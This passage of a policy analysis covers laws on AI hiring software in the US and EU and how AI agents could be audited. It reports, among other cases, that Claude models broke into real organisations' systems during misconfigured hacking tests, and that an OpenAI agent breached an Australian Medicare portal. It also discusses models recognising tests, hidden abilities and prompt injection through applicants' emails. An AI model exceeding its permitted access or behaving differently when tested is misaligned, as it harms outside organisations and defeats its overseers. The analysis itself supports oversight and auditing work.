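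Companies must normally let people opt out or appeal to a person. Under an exception for hiring, Zweifel-Keegan explains, an employer need not offer either if it uses the software solely to assess how well applicants could do the job, and the software works for that purpose without unlawful discrimination. The condition that the software works is the closest any of these US rules comes to requiring accuracy, but employers decide for themselves whether they meet it, and the rules set no minimum. An employer could claim the exception for an interview score that correlates only weakly with job performance.

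Two other duties are more like audits. A company that uses such software must assess its risks, including discrimination, and decide whether the benefits outweigh them. For software already in use, the company must finish the assessment by 31 December 2027 and send the agency a summary by April 2028. The agency or the attorney general can demand the full assessment, but applicants cannot.

The second is a yearly cybersecurity audit for companies whose handling of personal data poses a significant risk. These include companies above the revenue threshold that handle information on at least 250,000 people or households, or sensitive information on 50,000 people. The first reports are due in April 2028, 2029 or 2030, with the largest companies first. The auditor may be an employee but must be independent, and may not rely mainly on assurances from management. Audit topics include strong passwords,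 access controls, penetration testing and a way for outsiders to report flaws, and Paradox had failures in most of these areas.

Even so, the audit might not have covered McHire. The company that decides how to use the data must arrange the audit, and a vendor that handles applications only on its customers' instructions has to cooperate with their audits. A McDonald's franchisee with a few restaurants would probably be too small to need one. The agency receives a certificate that the audit took place, but not the findings.

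### The European Union: broad duties, checked by the vendor

The EU's AI Act of 2024 has the widest requirements. It classes AI for recruitment as "high-risk", including software that targets job adverts, filters applications or evaluates candidates. It applies to vendors outside the EU if they sell there or if someone uses their software's output there. Before selling a high-risk system, the vendor must:

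- use training and test data that are relevant and sufficiently representative, and examine them for bias that could lead to illegal discrimination, which in EU employment law includes discrimination by age and disability;
- build the system to log events automatically;
- design it so that a person can understand its limits and override it;
- achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy and state that level in the instructions;
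- protect it against attackers who try to change its use, outputs or performance.

Employers must assign trained people to oversee the system, keep its logs for at least six months, and tell applicants that they are using it. A rejected applicant can ask for an explanation of the system's role if the decision significantly affected her. To correct an error in her file, she would use the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR).

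The security duty may not cover every flaw found in hiring software. The intruders at Chattr apparently could accept or reject applicants, which changes a system's output. Carroll and Curry only read records at McHire. A flaw that exposes records fits better under the GDPR, which requires companies to keep personal data secure.

The vendor checks its own compliance with most of the duties. An outside body must approve some high-risk products, but a recruitment vendor follows a procedure called internal control, in which it reviews its own quality system and technical documents, declares that the product complies, and enters it in an EU database. The public can see the entry but not the test results, which the vendor gives to national authorities on request. Those authorities can investigate and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

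Self-assessment is cheaper and faster, and vendors know their products best, but the Act does not define an appropriate level of accuracy for a hiring tool, so vendors can choose their own. One vendor in the UK audits had accepted any accuracy better than random. Technical standards may eventually narrow this freedom, but they were late, which was the European Commission's main reason for proposing to delay the Act's high-risk duties. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, moved those duties for recruitment from August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

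The delay has a lasting effect because the Act exempts most systems already on the market when the duties begin, unless their design later changes significantly. This gives vendors a reason to release products before the deadline and avoid significant design changes afterward. Since February 2025, the Act has banned employers from using AI to infer people's emotions from their faces or voices at work, except for medical or safety reasons, and the Commission's guidelines extend this ban to recruitment.

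A vendor can argue that its tool is not high-risk because the tool does only a narrow or preparatory task, but the vendor must document its reasoning. A tool that profiles people is always high-risk, and a score that predicts how well someone will work is a form of profiling. An employer therefore cannot avoid the high-risk classification by giving the score less weight.

### What each law reaches

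| Law | Age and disability | Accuracy | Error in one person's file | Security | Tools the employer calls out of scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York City | No | No | No | No | Employer decides, with little checking |
| Colorado | No test; existing discrimination law applies | Vendor discloses known limits | Correction and human review, after rejection | No | Attorney general can disagree; draft rules presume influence |
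| Illinois | Yes, if AI has a discriminatory effect | No | No | No | Covers AI whatever its weight |
| California, civil rights | Yes; tests count as evidence | Only if the employer must justify the tool | No | No | Covers software that "facilitates" a decision |
| California, privacy | Part of the risk assessment | Tool must "work" for the hiring exception | Access, plus a general right to correct | Yearly audit for some companies | Real human review takes a tool out |
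| European Union | Vendor examines data for bias | Vendor sets and states a level | Explanation; correction under the GDPR | Yes, mainly against tampering | Vendor must document its reasons; profiling always counts |

### Whether federal law could override the states

In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. In the order, he claimed that Colorado's 2024 law might force AI models to produce false results to avoid unequal outcomes. The replacement law imposes no duty to prevent such outcomes, so this criticism does not apply well to it.

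An executive order cannot repeal a state law, but a federal regulation can override one if Congress has given the agency that power. EPIC's argument that federal agencies cannot erase state laws either, reported in Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State* (2026), is therefore too broad as a general rule. Still, it is hard to see which existing statute would let an agency cancel a state's rules on hiring software.

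Congress could override the state laws. In June 2026, Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill that would do so for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) describes the draft as covering state laws on AI development. If so, the bill would be more likely to override Colorado's requirements for vendors than its requirements for employers. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to survive November's midterm elections, though the elections could lead to a federal standard.

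The strongest argument for a single federal standard is that state definitions differ. An employer hiring in Denver and Los Angeles must apply two different definitions to the same match score, and CCIA warns of fragmented compliance. A federal law could set one definition without removing applicants' rights. If it only blocked state AI laws, applicants would lose their rights to explanations and corrections under Colorado law and get nothing in return. Illinois's rules and those in California's civil-rights code would be harder to override, because they mostly apply general discrimination law to software. Even if those rules were blocked, an applicant could still bring much the same claim under general discrimination law, unless Congress also exempted AI from it.

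## Checking AI agents: which lessons from hiring carry over

Most hiring tools that have faced audits and lawsuits produce a score or a label, and the employer decides what to do with it. An AI agent takes actions, such as sending messages or changing records, with limited human direction. Vendors already sell parts of a recruiting agent, such as HiredScore's Fetch for finding past applicants, Mercor's AI interviewer and Paradox's chatbot for booking interviews. An employer that combined them could fill a day with interviews for a vacancy before a recruiter had read any applications.

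### One vacancy, handled by an agent

Suppose a retailer uses an agent to hire shop staff. The agent has access to a recruiting email account, the company's calendars and its applicant records. It searches the records for people who applied before and invites some of them to apply again. It emails every applicant a few questions, reads the answers, books interviews with shop managers for some applicants, and marks the rest as rejected or withdrawn.

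Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply to a retailer that uses an AI agent to handle applications. The agent marks anyone who does not answer within 24 hours as withdrawn, which removes 100 men and 300 women. It then books interviews for 270 of the remaining 900 men and 210 of the remaining 700 women. If the retailer gives its auditor only the applicants who did not withdraw, both selection rates are 30% and the impact ratio is 1. Among everyone who applied, the rates are 27% and 21%, and the ratio is 0.78. A scoring tool normally does not change an applicant's status, but an agent can, and so can change the data that the auditor later uses.

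An auditor who asked about withdrawn applicants would find this problem. Most of the agent's other actions would not appear in a selection-rate audit at all:

| What the agent did or could do | Visible in a selection-rate audit? | Where a checker could find it |
|---|---|---|
| Booked interviews for some applicants | Yes, by sex and race | Applicant records |
| Marked slow repliers as withdrawn | Only if the data include them | History of status changes |
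| Could read every employee's calendar, though it needed only the shop managers' | No | List of permissions |
| Told an applicant the wrong hourly pay | No | Sent messages |
| Replaced a correct phone number with an old one | No | History of changes to records |
| Told ten managers about one applicant's medical condition | No | Sent messages |
| Switched to a new model two months after the audit | No | Version log |

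The past applicants whom the agent chose not to invite would be missing from the audit as well.

### Why a yearly audit suits agents badly

An agent needs credentials, such as a password or an access token, to send an email or change a record. Anyone who obtains them can do whatever the agent can. The intruders at Chattr, for example, could apparently reject applicants. An auditor can learn how much damage is possible by reading the agent's permissions, without any statistics.

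The vendor may also change the agent's model, instructions or tools at any time. If it did so every two weeks, the retailer would use about 26 versions between yearly audits, and each audit's results would apply only to the versions that produced its data.

Agents read text written by strangers, including résumés and emails. A language model cannot always distinguish its operator's instructions from instructions inside a document, so a hostile message might cause an agent to do something its employer never asked for. Preset replies apparently protected McHire's chatbot from such an attempt, but an agent that writes its own emails lacks that protection. Testing an agent on last year's applications may miss this problem, because those applicants may not have sent anything hostile.

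A single action can also do serious harm without affecting any average. One email with the wrong attachment could disclose the records of all 2,000 applicants without changing the impact ratio. Suppose the agent makes such a mistake once in 10,000 actions. A test of 200 actions would have about a 2% chance of including one, and a tester would need about 30,000 actions for a 95% chance. If the agent took 1,000 actions a day, the retailer could expect one of these mistakes every ten days. Preventing the agent from attaching applicant files to emails would take less work than a test that large, and would work however rare the mistake was.

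When agents from several vendors work together, it is hard to tell which one made an error. A sourcing agent might wrongly report that an applicant has no forklift licence, and another company's screening agent might then reject her. Kadaboina (2026), in *Pramāṇa*, notes that each vendor keeps records in its own format, so an outside auditor needs a custom connection to each one, and proposes a standard record for every important claim an agent makes. For the licence, the record would contain the claim, the source document, the exact passage, the time, and a digital fingerprint showing whether the document had changed. An auditor could then repeat the check and get a result of verified, rejected or unverifiable.

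This would help with errors of fact, but less with judgements. If a language model concluded that an applicant was unsuitable, running it again with identical settings might give a different answer. Kadaboina also acknowledges that an accurate record does not make a decision fair. The proposal has passed software tests and a formal check of its logic, but these don't show how well it would work for auditors checking real agents. Kadaboina lists Local Law 144 among laws that require a record of each decision so that an auditor can re-run it. This seems to be a mistake, because the city requires only totals by group. Records of individual decisions would be more useful for checking an agent.

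### What access a checker needs

Cen and Alur distinguish four things a company could show an auditor: the training data, the training procedure, the model's structure, and the finished model. They argue that an auditor can establish how a system behaves only from the finished model, because the same data and procedure can produce models that behave differently. They compare black-box access to crash-testing a car. An auditor who can also see the model's weights, the numbers it learnt in training, is more like someone who can also inspect every part of the car.

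Black-box access, unlike historical data, lets the auditor test situations that have not happened yet. The retailer's auditor could give a copy of the agent 500 invented applicants, some of whom reply late or mention a medical condition, and see what it sends each one.

Auditing an agent, though, takes more than access to the model, because the same model may be harmless if it can only read one calendar but dangerous if it can email every applicant. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), by Casper, Ezell and colleagues, argues that auditors also need access to a system's inner workings and to what the paper calls "outside-the-box" information, such as documentation, deployment details and the developer's own test results. Nearly everything in the retailer's table that a selection-rate audit would miss is outside-the-box information.

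Cen and Alur also describe an audit as a hypothesis test, in which the starting assumption determines who has the burden of proof. Missing evidence helps the company if the auditor presumes that the system is acceptable, and counts against the company if the auditor presumes that it isn't. When an employer publishes no audit, New York in effect presumes that the system is acceptable. The opposite presumption seems more sensible for an agent with broad permissions, because the employer has logs that applicants lack.

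### METR's reviews of Anthropic

The most detailed outside checks of AI agents have looked at how AI developers use them internally. In early 2026, METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, ran a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assesses the risk from misaligned agents inside those companies, meaning agents that pursue something other than what their developers intended. In a June progress report, METR (2026) argued that periodically assessing a whole company looks much more promising than the usual practice of assessing each model at release. A single check of a recruiting agent that changes every few weeks would also soon be out of date, so an employer could instead check its whole hiring process several times a year.

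METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports show how much a review depends on access. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR agreed with the conclusion, partly because of its own tests of the model, but considered the evidence in the report inadequate. Among other problems, Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and counted one missing answer as a "no".

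This is more useful than a pass or a fail, because METR could tell readers that a company had probably reached the right answer for poor reasons.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, makes eight claims about misalignment, including that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities. It acknowledges that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes, which could make their behaviour in tests a poor guide to their behaviour at work. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this part of the report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of it. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but did neither, and METR says it did not change its conclusions in response to Anthropic's feedback.

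Jurkovic and colleagues' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards. They thought the report fell far short of ruling out misalignment, and they were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. By contrast, nobody outside Workday has published even a general opinion of its privileged bias tests.

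*Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026) reported in October that METR's researchers could later use Anthropic's internal systems much as employees do. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reported that METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff at the company for eleven weeks to study how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. The staff interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power and staff numbers. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

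The public received less of the evidence this time. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because it could help other AI developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions, say that Anthropic had made redactions, and list the important evidence it could not discuss. These rights are valuable, and New York's published audits contain nothing similar. But readers still have to trust METR's interpretation of the redacted evidence, much of which METR says had several plausible interpretations.

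People also disagree about how far to trust METR. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. Gyges (2026) replies in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff, is not independent enough, and that Anthropic can take away any authority it has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would have to withdraw from an audit.

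Gyges is right about authority, because a bank cannot end its supervision when it dislikes the findings. The criticism of METR's independence is also fair, but New York's bias auditors have a conflict of interest too, because the vendor or employer pays them. METR also published conclusions that Anthropic is unlikely to have welcomed, which is some evidence of its independence.

### The White House accord

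On 29 September 2026, six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed a voluntary agreement with President Trump on the most advanced AI models. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers of oversight. A company should have internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they enter computer systems in unintended ways. An internal team and an outside auditor should each check those controls, and an independent committee of the board should receive the reports and make sure the problems get fixed.

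The accord had no dates at first. In December the companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December, and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying that each company "will aim" to have its board committee meet by the January date. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

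These dates oddly allow a company to hire its auditor a month before it has the standards that the auditor will presumably apply. The commitments Stan lists also set no minimum level of access and do not require anyone to publish the findings. One company could therefore give its auditor employee-level access while another provides only a folder of documents, and both would have met the deadline.

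Outsiders may not be able to compare the results with the government's own criteria either. Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune that the White House declined in August to publish its framework for evaluating models, which it had discussed with several AI companies. The accord creates no legal duties. According to Mascellino, Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves.

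Even so, the accord is better suited to checking agents than a bias audit is, because it covers access to computer systems and whether a company fixes the problems it finds. Its main limitation for hiring is that it applies to the companies that train the models, so an auditor at OpenAI would have no reason to notice that a retailer had given an agent access to every employee's calendar.

### Certificates and public tests

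A security certificate could cover the retailer's agent. For a SOC 2 report, the assessor would examine the vendor's controls on the agent's credentials if the vendor had included the agent in its system description, but would not normally test whether the agent quotes the right hourly pay. ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 standard, is broader than security but still covers only how companies manage AI. A vendor could meet it with a sensible process for approving updates and still approve a bad update.

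A certificate for a particular agent would be more informative if it stated which version, tools and permissions the assessor tested. But if it expired whenever one of these changed, a vendor that updated its agent every two weeks would hardly ever have a valid one. A practical compromise would be to rerun a fixed set of tests automatically after each update and call the assessor back only for a new permission or a failed test.

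Some organisations test agents without the developer's help and publish the results, as the security company Gray Swan does in its public tracker. Testers need only black-box access, so they can examine each new model once it is publicly available and compare developers on the same tasks. However, they see how a model behaves with their tools and instructions, and the retailer's agent would have different ones.

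### The evaluations that were connected to the internet

In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had broken into real organisations' computer systems during tests of hacking skills. The models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but the test environment was misconfigured and connected to the internet. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the same outside partner had built all the tests involved.

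Anthropic found three incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts. In August, staff assembling material for METR came across transcripts that the search had missed. These contained a fourth incident, which had gone unnoticed since January. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed, and the search found no other incident as serious. Using Claude was probably the only practical way to read so many, but it could have missed behaviour that it did not recognise as wrong.

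A check of group averages would have been useless here, since three incidents among 141,000 transcripts would barely affect any average. A security certificate for Anthropic might not have covered a partner's test environment. Trying to reach a public website from inside the environment before starting was the simplest check and the one most likely to have prevented the incidents. An automatic alert for connections to outside addresses could have stopped the models soon after they began.

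Tests of the models' behaviour had given some warning. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blames poor operational security and two tendencies in the models: motivated reasoning, and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic had already described both tendencies in the documents it publishes with new models. It knew that its models might act recklessly, but it didn't know that these ones could reach real targets. An auditor would have needed to examine both the models and the network to see the whole problem.

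The incidents also show why a company should not be the only one to explain its own failures. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) repeats a critic's complaint that Anthropic told Congress the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" and later retreated from that explanation. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei accepts that the company could have handled the matter better. A configuration error is easier to fix than a model's willingness to cause harm, so a company has an incentive to prefer the configuration error as an explanation. Anthropic has said it plans to work with METR on an independent review.

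### The Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government did not learn of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable". Mascellino lists OpenAI's disclosure among incidents in which models being tested reached beyond their test environments.

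Limiting where the agent could connect might have prevented the breach, as it might have at Anthropic. The Australian government could also have commissioned a penetration test of the portal without OpenAI's cooperation, though Paradox's yearly tests show that such tests don't guarantee security.

The delay is a separate failure, and the right check depends on its cause. If OpenAI knew about the breach in June, it needed a firm deadline for telling the portal's owner. If it found out much later, it needed faster monitoring. An outside auditor with access to OpenAI's logs and incident records could establish which happened. A public tracker of how agents behave in tests would not show when OpenAI learned of the breach.

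The accord's four layers do not clearly address late notice. As Mascellino describes them, they require repairs and reports to the board, but not notifying the organisation whose system the model entered. A board committee could consider the matter closed before that organisation had heard about it. European data protection law is stricter about personal data, and normally gives a company 72 hours to report a breach to the regulator. If the retailer's agent told ten managers about an applicant's medical condition, the applicant would have a similar interest in prompt notice, and a yearly audit would come far too late even if it covered messages.

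### Whether New York's law is a fair comparison

One could object that Local Law 144 is too narrow, and the city has enforced it too little, to teach us much about auditing agents. If it has achieved little, that may be the fault of this particular law. A better one could require access to logs and permissions, require repeat tests after major updates, and let a regulator demand records. METR's reviews support this objection by showing that capable auditors with good access can find errors in a company's argument and publish their disagreement.

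Some of the same problems arose under much better checks. The UK regulator examined recruitment vendors in detail, but only with their consent and without naming them. Paradox's penetration testers were looking for security flaws but missed those in McHire. METR had weeks of access to Anthropic but could not publish most of its best evidence. In the UK audits and METR's work, the company could refuse the check or limit what the public learnt from it. A legal right to enter, demand records and publish would change that, but a longer list of audit questions would not.

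None of the hiring cases tested a compulsory audit with full access, so this reply does not show that one would fail. Anthropic's fourth incident gives some reason for optimism, because it was discovered only when staff were preparing to show their records to an outsider.
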